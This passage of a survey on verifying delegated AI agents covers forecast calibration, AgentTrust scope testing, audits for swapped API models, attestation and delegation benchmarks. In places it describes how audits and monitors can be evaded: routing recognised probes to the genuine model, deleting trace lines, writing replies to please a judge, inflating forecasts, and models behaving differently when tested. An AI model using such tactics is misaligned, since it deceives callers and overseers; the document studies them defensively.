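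A preliminary study, *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), found one exception to the general overconfidence. It asked agents to score their own work after they had rebuilt existing programs from scratch. Claude Opus 5 usually rated itself too low, typically by more than 10 points. But it scored about 97% on these tasks, which left little room to rate itself too high. On one program where it did badly, it estimated its score at around 70%, far above the actual figure.

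| Source | Models | Time of forecast | Error in the average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | after | 34 to 55 points too high |
| Ofengenden and Andriushchenko | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 (before mid-2026) | after | about 20 points too high |
| Ofengenden and Andriushchenko | Claude Opus 5 (mid-2026) | after | usually too low |
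| Khaitan and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra (mid-2026) | before | 51 points too high |
| Suvarna and colleagues | GLM-5.2 (2026) | before | 13 to 15 points too high |
| Suvarna and colleagues | Tmax-9B, Qwen3.5-9B (small models, 2026) | before | 22 to 41 points too high |
| Cole and colleagues | fourteen models, including the strongest of November 2026 | after | 13 to 40 points too high |

The rows don't show whether models are improving, because the tasks differ. The two largest errors come from tasks the models mostly failed, and an agent that rarely succeeds has more room to overestimate itself.

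### What a caller can do with a biased forecast

Suppose a caller pays $5 per attempt at a task and gets $10 of value if the attempt succeeds. Delegating is worthwhile on average only if the chance of success is above 50%. GPT-5.2-Codex's average forecast after the work was 73%, but its true success rate was 35%. If a provider made the same error before the work, the caller would expect to gain $2.30 per task (0.73 × 10 − 5) but would lose an average of $1.50 (0.35 × 10 − 5).

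A caller with a track record can correct this by recalibration, which means replacing each forecast with the success rate that followed similar forecasts in the past. How much this helps depends on the provider's discrimination. Imagine two providers that both average 73% and succeed 35% of the time:

- The first forecasts 73% for every task. After recalibration every forecast becomes 35%, so the caller declines everything. It avoids the loss of 1.5 per task but gains nothing.
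- The second forecasts 90% for half its tasks, of which 60% succeed, and 56% for the other half, of which 10% succeed. Taken literally, both forecasts are above 50%, so the caller would delegate everything and lose the same 1.5 per task. After recalibration it delegates only the first half, and gains 0.60 × 10 − 5 = 1 on each of those tasks.

Recalibration can't improve discrimination if higher forecasts stay higher after the correction, because the order of the tasks, and therefore the AUROC, stays the same. Kaddour and colleagues recalibrated GPT's forecasts by fitting a curve to the outcomes. This cut the calibration error, the average gap between forecasts and success rates among tasks with similar forecasts, from 0.42 to 0.01, whereas the search for bugs had only cut it to 0.30. But with an AUROC of 0.58, the corrected forecasts would still be of little help in deciding which changes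 to accept.

The forecasts from Khaitan and colleagues leave more to work with:

| Forecast | Problems | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

If a solution is worth 10 and an attempt costs 5, the caller should attempt none of these problems, because no group has a success rate above 50%. If an attempt costs 2, attempting all 87 would cost 174 and bring in 90, while attempting only the nine problems with forecasts of 80% or more would cost 18 and bring in 30. There were only nine solutions, some of which relied on the same argument, so another set of problems might give quite different rates. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the AUROC is roughly 0.52 to 0.91.

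Recalibration also works only if the provider's bias stays steady. To estimate a success rate of about 35% to within 10 points, a caller needs nearly 90 outcomes from tasks with similar forecasts, all from the same version of the provider. The correction may not carry over to harder tasks. It may also fail if the provider starts inflating its forecasts to win work, a possibility that *The Confidence Game* (2026) studies.

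A caller that asks twenty providers for forecasts and hires the one with the highest will also tend to pick one that has overestimated its chance of success, even if the forecasts are right on average. The same effect may explain part of GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's large error, since the model chose its own problems based on its estimated chance of solving them. The caller should therefore recalibrate each provider's forecasts before comparing them.

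A track record can improve discrimination if the caller looks at more than the forecasts in it. The planner might notice that Clause Digest does well on leases and badly on insurance contracts, even though its forecasts are the same for both. *CADMAS-CTX* (2026) proposes that a caller keep a separate record for each skill and type of task. The caller scores a provider by its average result minus a penalty for uncertainty, so that two lucky successes do not outweigh a long record. It delegates only if the provider's score beats the caller's own by a set margin.

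*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with estimates based on past experience. The experience-based estimates helped most when a model's own confidence did not distinguish well between success and failure. In one comparison, they raised AUROC from 0.77 to between 0.88 and 0.89 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, but only from 0.88 to between 0.90 and 0.91 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and hardly at all for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

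### Training agents to forecast failure

An operator could instead train its agent to give better forecasts, but the choice of reward matters. In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) had two small models invent tasks and judge eight times whether each one was feasible. The reward was the share of judgments that agreed with the majority. The models became more consistent and somewhat better at recognising unanswerable questions in an outside test. But Kale and Dhami did not check whether the models could do the tasks they had invented, and a model that wrongly judged every task feasible would have earned the full reward.

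Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, used actual outcomes. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld. At every step it stated its chance of eventually succeeding, *c*. After the episode it received a reward for each forecast of

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

where *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This rule makes honesty the best policy. If the true chance is 30%, a forecast of 30% earns 0.79 on average, and a forecast of 90% earns only 0.43.

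Across four versions of the training, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. The average forecast fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only 6% of steps belonged to successful episodes. An agent could be just as well calibrated if it always gave the same low forecast, so Hathidara also tested discrimination and controlled for two misleading sources of it.

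In Hathidara's experiments, failed episodes ran longer than successful ones, so most late steps belonged to failures. A rule that lowered the forecast at every step, using no information about the task, distinguished successes from failures better than the trained agent did across all steps. Over the first three steps, however, the rule did no better than chance, while training raised the agent's AUROC from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. An agent trained only to write its forecasts in the right format barely improved.

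An agent can also tell successes from failures by recognising hard tasks, without knowing whether a particular attempt is going well. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, training did not significantly improve the agent's ability to tell them apart. The agent had learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail. In a second simulation, TextWorld, training improved this ability in the first few steps, but the gain disappeared over the whole episode.

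If larger models respond to this training the same way, the planner could use a trained provider's forecasts to decide which contracts to hand over. It would still need another way to check whether a particular summary was right.

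## Testing from outside: AgentTrust and audits for swapped models

A caller can also send a provider test tasks and observe what it does. In August 2026 the software company Red Hat presented AgentTrust, an open-source tool that tests whether an agent keeps to the skills listed on its Agent Card. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) explains the method using the example of a weather agent that advertises one skill, looking up the current weather in cities.

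### From Agent Card to trust score

AgentTrust reads the card and generates three kinds of test message, or probe:

- In-scope probes ask for the advertised skill, such as the weather in Paris.
- Out-of-scope probes ask for something unrelated, such as scheduling a meeting, which the agent should refuse.
- Near-miss probes use the vocabulary of the skill but ask for something else. A question about how much snow Boston got last winter concerns the weather, but not current conditions.

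A language model judges each reply and scores it from 0 to 1 for staying within the card's limits. If the tester can see the agent's internal workings, AgentTrust also searches the trace (the step-by-step log of what the agent did) for tool calls. It treats the tools the agent uses on in-scope probes as the baseline for normal behaviour, and the judge decides whether each tool fits an advertised skill. The trace can lower a score but not raise it.

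| What the trace contains | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| No violation | The judge's score stands |
| A tool that fits the advertised skill, used on a request outside it | Halved |
| No tool call, on a request where the agent normally makes one | Zero for that probe |
| A tool that fits no advertised skill | Zero for the whole agent |
| A tool call that returned an error | AgentTrust leaves the error out of the scoring |

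Red Hat describes three patterns of violation. In one, the weather agent uses its weather tool to answer a question about hiking trails near Denver. In another, it refuses a request, but the trace shows that it used an unadvertised tool first. A tester who saw only the reply would give it a high score. In the third, the agent is asked for the weather in Tokyo and describes the city's general climate from memory. Violations were most common on near-miss probes. Red Hat doesn't report how many agents or probes it tested, or how many violations AgentTrust missed, so we can't tell from these examples how well the tool works.

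The judge has to interpret a vague Agent Card. The weather agent's description covers current conditions, but its tags include "forecast", so the judge can't tell whether a question about tomorrow is in scope. Agent Cards also list skills rather than tools, so the judge must decide which tools belong to which skill, and a single mistake can reduce an honest agent's score to zero. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of legitimate tools, an agent with 20 tools would have an 18% chance of scoring zero. Red Hat acknowledges that an agent with dozens of tools is hard to test, that the judge may share the agent's weaknesses, and that a dishonest agent could write replies designed to please the judge.

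AgentTrust also tests whether an agent stays within its role, not whether its work is correct. Clause Digest would probably score well. It could refuse to schedule meetings, use only the tool that reads contracts, and still return a fluent summary that mixes up the two parties. The caller needs tasks with known answers, like those Mittal proposes, to detect such errors.

### Audits of the model behind a service

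Many operators rent a model from another company through an API (a software interface), so either the operator or the supplier can make old test results worthless by replacing the model.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5. They found 17 resellers, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They then tested eight models at each of three resellers with LLMmap, a tool that identifies a model from its answers to a set of questions. LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 services to a different model from the one advertised. Two resellers' "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. However, four of the 11 matched a newer or larger model, which a dishonest reseller would have little reason to supply. In a trial where the researchers knew which model was running, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest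 cases and missed 5% of swaps.

Most of the other audits compare a service's replies with those of a genuine copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set the pattern. They took pairs of replies to the same prompt and counted the positions at which both had the same token. If the service runs the genuine model, its replies should match the genuine ones as often as they match each other. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

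*A* + *B* − 2*C*

where *A* is the average number of matches between two replies from the service, *B* the average between two genuine replies, and *C* the average between one of each. It is close to zero for identical models. With about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test detected compressed or watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of trials. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models.

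A dishonest supplier can evade this test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that when a compressed model answered only 20% of requests, the test flagged the service about as often as it would flag an honest one. A supplier could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Simpler checks worked no better. Compressing Llama 3 70B lowered its score on MMLU, a standard exam for language models, only from 78.2% to 77.8%. Asking a model its name also fails, because the supplier can add a hidden instruction to give a different one.

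Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, therefore used ordinary user prompts and sent each one only once. For each of 100 prompts, they collected one reply from the service and 100 from the genuine model, scored all the replies by how unexpected their wording was to the genuine model, and found the percentile of the service's reply. If the models are the same, these percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from an even spread:

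ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*<sub>*i*</sub>]²

Here *n* is the number of prompts and *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is the *i*-th smallest percentile. The test detected strong (4-bit) compression more often than Gao's did, but both usually missed milder (8-bit) compression.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, present an audit called IRIS, which asks for random digits or strings. Language models choose these with characteristic biases, so some replies give a substitute away. If a share ε of requests goes to the substitute, and a share *q* of its replies are giveaways that the genuine model almost never produces, the number of requests needed to keep the chance of missing the swap below δ is

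*m* = ln(1/δ) / (ε*q*)

If a supplier sends 10% of requests to a substitute model and half of that model's replies reveal the swap, the audit needs 60 requests to keep the chance of missing it to 5%. Halving the swapped share doubles that number, or quadruples it if the two models are so similar that no single reply clearly identifies the substitute. These probes look nothing like ordinary work, so a supplier that recognised them could answer them with the genuine model and avoid detection.

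Honest services also differ from one another. IRIS could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of suppliers of the same open model, which its designers attribute to differences in compression and low-level software. Zhu and colleagues found that Gao's test flagged one service in every trial because its replies lacked an initial space. After they restored the space, the test flagged it in only 21% of trials.

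Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed an audit that allows for such differences. It measures how surprising each reply is to the advertised model:

*z* = Σ(*s*<sub>*t*</sub> − *H*<sub>*t*</sub>) / √(Σσ<sub>*t*</sub>²)

Here, *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is how surprising the token at position *t* is, *H*<sub>*t*</sub> is the average surprise if the model had chosen that token itself, and σ<sub>*t*</sub>² is the variance. An unusual setting tends to shift *z* for all replies together, while a substitute model produces individual replies with unusually high *z*. The audit therefore finds the temperature setting at which the average *z* is closest to zero and counts the replies with *z* above 3. It flags a service only if this count is higher than the genuine model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. The limit was between five and eight replies out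 of 200.

| Audit | Requests | Swap tested | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 | Compressed or watermarked model, all requests | 77% (median) | 5% by design |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | 4-bit compressed model, averaged over swapped shares from 0 to 100% | 39–64% | 5% by design |
| Zhang and colleagues (IRIS) | 80 | Different model, 30% of requests | 85% (average) | 1.7% |
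| Mei and colleagues | 200 | Different model, 10% of requests | 99% (median) | at most 6.9% on any honest service |

The detection rates are not directly comparable, because some swaps are much harder to detect than others. The 85% for IRIS excludes 54 of the 272 model pairs because they were too hard to tell apart. Mei and colleagues' audit had difficulty detecting the previous release of the same model, and it almost never detected one deployment of that release on longer replies. But when Mei and colleagues recalibrated Gao's and Zhu's tests to allow for the same honest differences, neither test detected the 10% swaps they tried.

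These audits are more useful to an operator checking its supplier than to a caller checking an agent. Most of them need a copy of the genuine model, which outsiders can't get for closed models such as GPT-5. They also assume direct access to the model, but an agent adds its own instructions. In 79% to 99% of trials, Mei and colleagues' audit flagged a service that openly added its own instructions.

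Running the right model doesn't guarantee good work either. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but the model answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly through those resellers, compared with 83.8% through Google's own service. The planner would learn more from testing Clause Digest on contracts than from identifying its model.

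### How many clean tests are enough

If a provider fails on a share *p* of tasks, it will pass *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After *n* passes and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which such a run would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

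| Tests passed, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Exposing a bad provider therefore takes far fewer tests than confirming a good one. Clause Digest, which is right 60% of the time, would have less than a 5% chance of passing six tests in a row. To support the claim that a provider fails less than 1% of the time, a lawyer would have to prepare answers for 299 contracts.

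A caller shouldn't insist on a perfect record, though. A provider that is right 95% of the time has only about a 5% chance of passing 59 tests without a mistake. The caller can allow for failures by running more tests, since one failure in 93 tests, or two in 124, also supports a failure rate below 5%. It should choose the number of tests in advance, because testing until the result looks good would mislead it. It should also account for how many providers it has tested, because out of twenty that each fail on 5% of tasks, about one will pass all 59 tests by luck.

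The calculation assumes that the tests resemble the real work. Ideally, the planner would draw them at random from the contracts it handles. Fifty-nine versions of one lease would reveal little about how well a provider handles insurance policies. The results also wouldn't be independent, because a provider that could handle one version could probably handle the others.

It also assumes that the provider has not changed the service since the tests. A caller can check this by comparing the service with its own past behaviour, which requires no copy of the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) does this with prompts for which two or more next tokens are almost equally likely, so that even a small change in the model can alter the answer. If a service reveals its token probabilities, the method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*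 (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) can detect a single step of further training from one output token per request. Both methods monitor models, so they could miss a change in an agent's tools or instructions.

Finally, the provider must behave in tests as it does in real work. Advanced models sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour, and passing more tests can't correct for that.

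### What neither tests nor source code can settle

Even if all these assumptions hold, a clean record only puts an upper limit on how often a provider is likely to fail. It doesn't show which inputs make it fail. Suppose Clause Digest confused the parties only in contracts that named one particular company. If such contracts made up 1% of the planner's work, a random set of 299 tests would have about a 5% chance of including none of them. If the company was a new client, even thousands of old contracts would not reveal the fault. For any finite set of tests, some program passes all of them and fails on another input.

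The difficulty remains even when the source code is available. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given property of behaviour, unless every program has the property or none does. Suppose a checker could decide, for any given agent, whether it would ever return a summary that confused the parties. Someone could take any other program and build an agent that ran it and returned such a summary only after it finished. The checker could then decide, for any given program, whether it finishes, which Alan Turing had proved impossible in 1936.

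Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that is always right about every program. It allows a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and proofs about particular programs, especially ones designed to be easy to analyse. It does not apply to a language model on its own with limited input and output length, because someone could in principle try every input. But Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about 10<sup>5,108</sup> possible texts of 1,000 tokens, too many to try. A proof would also need a formal definition of a correct contract summary, which nobody has.

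A caller can still limit the damage without predicting everything an agent might do. If it runs the agent on a machine with no network access, the agent can't send a confidential contract elsewhere. Software can also check each tool call as the agent makes it and block any that break a rule. Red Hat wants to develop AgentTrust so that it can stop violations, not just find them afterwards. These measures can prevent forbidden actions, but they wouldn't stop Clause Digest from confusing the parties to a contract.

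### What traces add

A complete trace, or log of an agent's steps, can reveal the unadvertised tool that the weather agent used before refusing a request. Inputs and outputs alone would not reveal it. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that develops standards for monitoring software, sets out a common format for such logs in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. In spring 2026 it still labelled these conventions as in development.

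A trace under this standard consists of spans, each of which records one operation. The operations include creating or invoking an agent, calling a model, executing a tool and retrieving documents. When one agent invokes another, the span can hold the following information:

| Information | When to record it |
|---|---|
| Type of operation | Always |
| Company that supplies the model | Always |
| Type of error | If the operation ended in an error |
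| Agent's name, description and version | When available |
| Model requested | When available |
| Model that replied, and number of tokens used | Recommended |
| Messages given to the model | Only if someone switches this on |

By default, then, a trace may not contain the contract that Clause Digest received. It also wouldn't mark a confident but wrong summary as a failure, because no operation ended in an error. A trace is more useful for finding where a mistake began once the planner knows that a summary is wrong. For example, it might show that Clause Digest never opened the appendix that defines the parties.

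The value of a trace also depends on who writes it. Honeycomb, a company that sells monitoring software, advises having the calling agent record the handover and the called agent record its own model and tool calls. The planner's log would then show when the planner handed the job to Clause Digest and how long it took. All information about the work itself would come from software that Clause Digest's operator controls.

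Such a trace is another self-description. The operator could leave out a tool call or name a better model, and the format provides no way to detect this. Even an honest operator may record false information from others. For example, a reseller that had swapped the model could return the advertised name with each reply, and the operator's software would copy it into the log. OpenTelemetry warns that the recorded supplier may not be the real one, since many services use the same interface as OpenAI.

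AgentTrust's ability to detect hidden tool use therefore depends on who controls the log. AgentTrust suits a company that tests its own agents, or a platform that runs other firms' agents and keeps the logs itself. A dishonest outside operator could delete the incriminating line. To guard against this, the caller can look for records that the operator did not write. For example, if Clause Digest's trace shows a search in a legal database, the database's own log should show it too. The caller could also require the agent to send all its tool calls through a server that the caller controls.

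A detailed trace is still better than a bare claim of success, because it contains more statements that other records could contradict. A later section examines skill profiles that researchers compiled from traces.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware can provide evidence of what software is running without relying on the operator's honesty. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot secretly read or alter. When a program starts there, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the code and signs it with a key built into the chip. If the program does the same for the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), a caller can compare both fingerprints with published ones and confirm which software and model are running.

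Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown by running a small Llama model on an Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected version produced 943 tokens per second and the ordinary version 971, a difference of about 3%. With a single request, the protected version was about 15% slower. Adoption is a more serious obstacle, because the operator has to use suitable hardware and agree to provide attestations, and someone has to publish fingerprints for the genuine software and weights. The caller also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

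A weaker form of attestation doesn't need a special chip. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) proposes linking each Agent Card to an approved identity in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. This ties the card to a particular deployment, but the caller has to trust whoever runs the system.

Hardware attestation is better than statistical audits at showing which model is running. It can detect even slight compression because it doesn't rely on differences in style. If each reply comes with proof that it came from the protected program, mixing in a few replies from another model doesn't help a cheat. But attestation wouldn't make Clause Digest confuse the parties any less often.

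Attestation is most useful when combined with tests. If a provider passes 59 tests and the caller later sees the same fingerprints, the caller knows that the code and model have not changed. The version number on an Agent Card cannot prove this. But the fingerprints must cover everything that affects the work. If Clause Digest's code runs on secure hardware but sends each contract to a model elsewhere, its supplier could replace that model without changing the fingerprint.

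## DecisionBench: choosing providers from measured skill profiles

Test results and traces can help a caller choose between providers if someone condenses them into a profile of what each provider does well. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models acting as callers make good use of such profiles. It let eleven models from seven vendors hand parts of a task to one another. The models ranged from small ones such as MiniMax-M2.5 to the strongest of spring 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

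The tasks came from three existing benchmarks. GAIA contains research questions that require searching and reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, each with its own rules. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model calls software tools correctly over several turns. The researchers used about a fifth of the tasks to build the profiles and the other 425 to test the callers. They ran eleven models on each of these 425 tasks under five conditions, for a total of 23,375 runs.

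A caller could do all the work itself or delegate up to ten times per task. Each time it delegated, the model it chose saw only the caller's instructions, not the earlier conversation.

### Computed statistics and vendor claims

To compute a profile, a program labels each step of a model's traces with at most one of seven skills. It uses fixed rules based on features such as the name of the tool and the length of the input. The profile then gives the model's pass rate on tasks that involved each skill. This extract comes from the profile of Claude Opus 4.7, which covers 105 tasks:

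| Skill | Tasks passed | Pass rate | Rank among models measured | Listed as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a company's rules | 9 of 11 | 82% | 2nd of 10 | strength |
| Numerical computation | 27 of 34 | 79% | 3rd of 11 | strength |
| Calling tools in the right format | 41 of 52 | 79% | 5th of 11 | strength |
| Keeping track of a conversation | 57 of 73 | 78% | 5th of 11 | weakness |
| Finding information | 35 of 46 | 76% | 4th of 11 | weakness |
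| Handling long inputs | 12 of 22 | 55% | 2nd of 8 | weakness |

In the profile, a skill counts as a strength or weakness relative to the model's other skills, but a caller needs to know how the model compares with other models. For example, long inputs are listed as a weakness of Opus 4.7, although only one of the other models measured did better on them. The task counts also add up to 238, so a single success evidently counts towards several skills, including any that the model performed badly during the task.

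One person compiled a different set of profiles from vendors' statements and public leaderboards. For tool calls, the Opus 4.7 profile cites the vendor's figure of 77.3% on the MCP-Atlas benchmark. BFCL had not yet published a score for Opus 4.7, so the person inferred its ability from that of an older model, Opus 4.1. *Explainable Model Routing for Agentic Workflows* (2026) builds skill profiles from third parties' benchmark scores.

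For a third set, two language models from outside the group, Grok-4 and Llama 4 Maverick, read the traces and wrote separate summaries. The two models agreed only moderately about which skills a model was best at, with an average correlation of 0.54.

### Where the callers sent their work

In one condition, callers knew only the names of the other models. In the remaining four, they could look up a full profile of any model during the task. In three of these four, the caller's prompt also included a summary listing three strengths and two weaknesses of each of the ten other models. The table shows how often callers chose the model with the highest pass rate for the relevant skill. The numbers in the third column are calculated from the published percentages.

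| What the caller had | Delegations scored | Sent to the best-scoring model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 48 | 14.2% |
| Vendor claims, preloaded | 227 | 17 | 7.5% |
| Computed statistics, preloaded | 250 | 52 | 20.8% |
| Judges' summaries, preloaded | 233 | 36 | 15.5% |
| Computed statistics, on demand only | 122 | 36 | 29.5% |

A caller choosing at random among ten models would pick the best-scoring one about 10% of the time. Gao, Wang and colleagues conclude that callers should get profiles through a lookup tool rather than in the prompt. They suggest that a preloaded list leads callers to react to familiar names instead of reading the profiles.

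The evidence for that advice is weak. Even if every delegation were independent, a gap as large as the one between 20.8% and 29.5% would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The delegations weren't independent, because a few models made a large share of them.

Part of the improvement over names only may also come from an instruction that callers given only names did not get. In the four conditions with profiles, the prompt told callers to delegate only if another model had a materially higher pass rate or an ability they lacked, and not if the gain was worth less than the cost.

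Callers with on-demand profiles delegated to the best-scoring model 36 times, compared with 48 times for callers with names only. The model still received a higher percentage of their delegations because they delegated to the other models far less, 86 times compared with 291. The profiles, the instruction or both made callers more selective.

### How the benchmark defines the best model

The "best" model for a skill is the one with the highest pass rate in the early runs, and the computed profiles list those same pass rates. A caller can therefore get a perfect score by picking the model with the highest listed rate, whether or not that model would do the job best. Callers given vendor claims had to pick the same model without seeing the pass rates. Their 7.5% score shows that the public claims led them to different models than the early runs would have, but it doesn't show that those models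 did worse work.

Some of the figures are also too uncertain to support a ranking. For 9 passes in 11 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run pass rate is 48% to 98%. Even for 41 passes in 52 tasks, the interval is roughly 65% to 89%, wide enough that the order of many models could change.

The program chose the relevant skill by finding the most common skill in the caller's own steps before it delegated, not the skill that the delegated work required. If a caller made ten tool calls and then handed over a calculation, the program would look for the best model at tool calls, and the caller could lose the point even if it had correctly chosen the best model at arithmetic.

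In the four conditions with profiles, 688 of the 832 scored delegations (83%) were labelled with the same skill, calling tools in the right format, which is the default label for most tool calls. For those delegations, the measure mainly recorded whether callers chose one particular model. The published delegation rates imply about 3,300 delegations in all, but the benchmark scored only 1,171, presumably because the others had no labelled steps before them.

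The result still shows that callers' choices respond to the information they receive. Callers that had the computed statistics made choices that matched them more often than callers that had only names or vendor claims. To show that they also chose better providers, the researchers would have to score the delegated work, using providers whose ability they had measured on separate tasks.

### Why the final results did not improve

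The success rate on whole tasks did not differ detectably between the conditions. It was 0.1 percentage points higher with on-demand profiles than with names only (95% interval −1.4 to +1.7). On-demand profiles did reduce the average cost per task, by 2% to 8% depending on the benchmark.

Callers delegated so rarely that better choices of provider could hardly have raised the average. On τ-bench, they delegated 89 times in 7,260 runs. With on-demand profiles, they delegated about once in five GAIA tasks and once in 17 BFCL tasks.

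The average also hides large differences between models. With on-demand profiles, Gemini 3 Flash chose the best-scoring model three times as often, and its success rate on GAIA rose from 40.6% to 57.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate fell by 4.5 points. Gemini's result probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers ran each combination only once and picked this one out as the largest improvement.

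Gao, Wang and colleagues estimate that perfect delegation would add 27 points on GAIA, 15 on τ-bench and 31 on BFCL. They calculated this without running it, by assuming that the caller hands the whole task to the model with the best early pass rate for the main skill, and that this model succeeds at that rate. The highest of several uncertain pass rates is likely to be partly luck, which inflates the estimate.

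Much of the estimated gain also comes from replacing a weak model with a strong one. MiniMax-M2.5, for example, would go from 17% to 80% on GAIA. An operator willing to pay for the stronger model could give it the task directly. Delegation is worthwhile only when a job has parts that suit different providers, or when a cheap model can do some of them.

### What the handover loses

The estimate also assumes that the provider receives all the information it needs. If information lost in the handover cut the provider's success rate to 70% of its early level, the gains would shrink to between 6 and 19 points.

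*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) measured such losses by having models delegate to copies of themselves. Because caller and provider were equally able, any difference had to come from how they divided the work. The tasks asked for several unrelated facts, such as the publication years of five books. A single agent could search the web itself, while an orchestrator had to pass its questions to providers that could. The table gives the average accuracy of four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

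| Arrangement | Facts from before the models' training ended | More recent facts |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent with web search | 77% | 75% |
| Orchestrator that may delegate | 74% | 64% |
| Orchestrator that must delegate | 77% | 66% |

Delegation did not consistently improve performance. Across 32 combinations of model, subject and period, optional delegation did worse than the single agent in 22 and better in 7. Compulsory delegation did worse in 21 and better in 10.

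Orchestrators often distorted the question by adding details from memory. For example, a user asked when the book *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, came out, but GPT-5 told its provider to find the release year of a song with the same title. The provider answered 2015, which was correct for the song but not the novel. When GPT-5 specified what kind of work a recent title was, it was right only 4% to 6% of the time.

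Providers also failed to tell the orchestrator about problems. When a website blocked a page, a single agent could see the error and try elsewhere, and it answered 73% of the affected questions correctly. With delegation, accuracy was only 52% to 54% because the orchestrator saw only the provider's final answer. Telling providers to report blocked pages raised GPT-5's accuracy on recent economic growth figures from 43% to 51% when delegation was optional, still far below the single agent's 89%. The same instruction lowered the accuracy of another model, gpt-oss-120b, from 70% to 62%.

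Real callers usually delegate to a provider with different abilities or tools, which may outweigh these losses. The losses also affect how a caller should read a track record. If the planner asks Clause Digest about the wrong party to a contract, an accurate answer may be recorded as a failure, so a fair record should include the request as well as the outcome. DecisionBench's profiles avoid this problem because each model worked alone on complete tasks, but for the same reason they don't show how well a model handles another agent's instructions.

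### When callers have to delegate

Profiles should matter more when a caller cannot do the work itself. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 tasks, such as finding the cause of a software failure or writing a long survey. The orchestrator could not use tools or answer alone, so it had to choose among six cheaper models using descriptions written from public information.

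All the orchestrators had the same providers and the same descriptions, but their average scores ranged from 25 for Qwen3-30B to 50 for GPT-5.4. So besides having good descriptions, a caller has to divide the job sensibly and combine the answers, and the orchestrators scored lowest on this last step.

The researchers then gave orchestrators three kinds of advice drawn from earlier traces: general workflows, short practical tips, and model cards. A language model wrote the cards by examining how each provider had handled its part of a job and noting its strengths, its failures and the work it suited. With all three kinds of advice, GPT-5.4 improved on each of the four types of task. The researchers then removed one kind of advice at a time.

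| Advice removed | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Workflows | −1.2 points |
| Practical tips | −1.8 points |
| Model cards | −2.5 points |

The model cards mattered most, which suggests that orchestrators learned something from records of conduct that was missing from the public descriptions. The differences are small, however, given that repeated runs of other SwarmBench settings typically varied by around one point. Gao, Jin and colleagues also drew the advice from runs on SwarmBench itself and describe no separate set of test tasks, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with those tasks. When they gave Claude Haiku 4.5 advice from other kinds of task, its score on wide web searches fell from 19 to between 11 and 18. Callers should therefore be wary of using a profile for work unlike the tasks it was based on.

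These cards were in the orchestrator's prompt from the start, so preloading does not always fail. Arya and Jain (2026), in *Partial Routing*, also preloaded a profile, but replaced its scores with instructions. They had an expensive model and a cheap one do the same tasks alone, and a language model then compared their traces for each kind of work, such as planning or styling a web page. A formula turned the comparison into advice for the expensive model:

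*D* = δ × saving − (1 − δ) × risk

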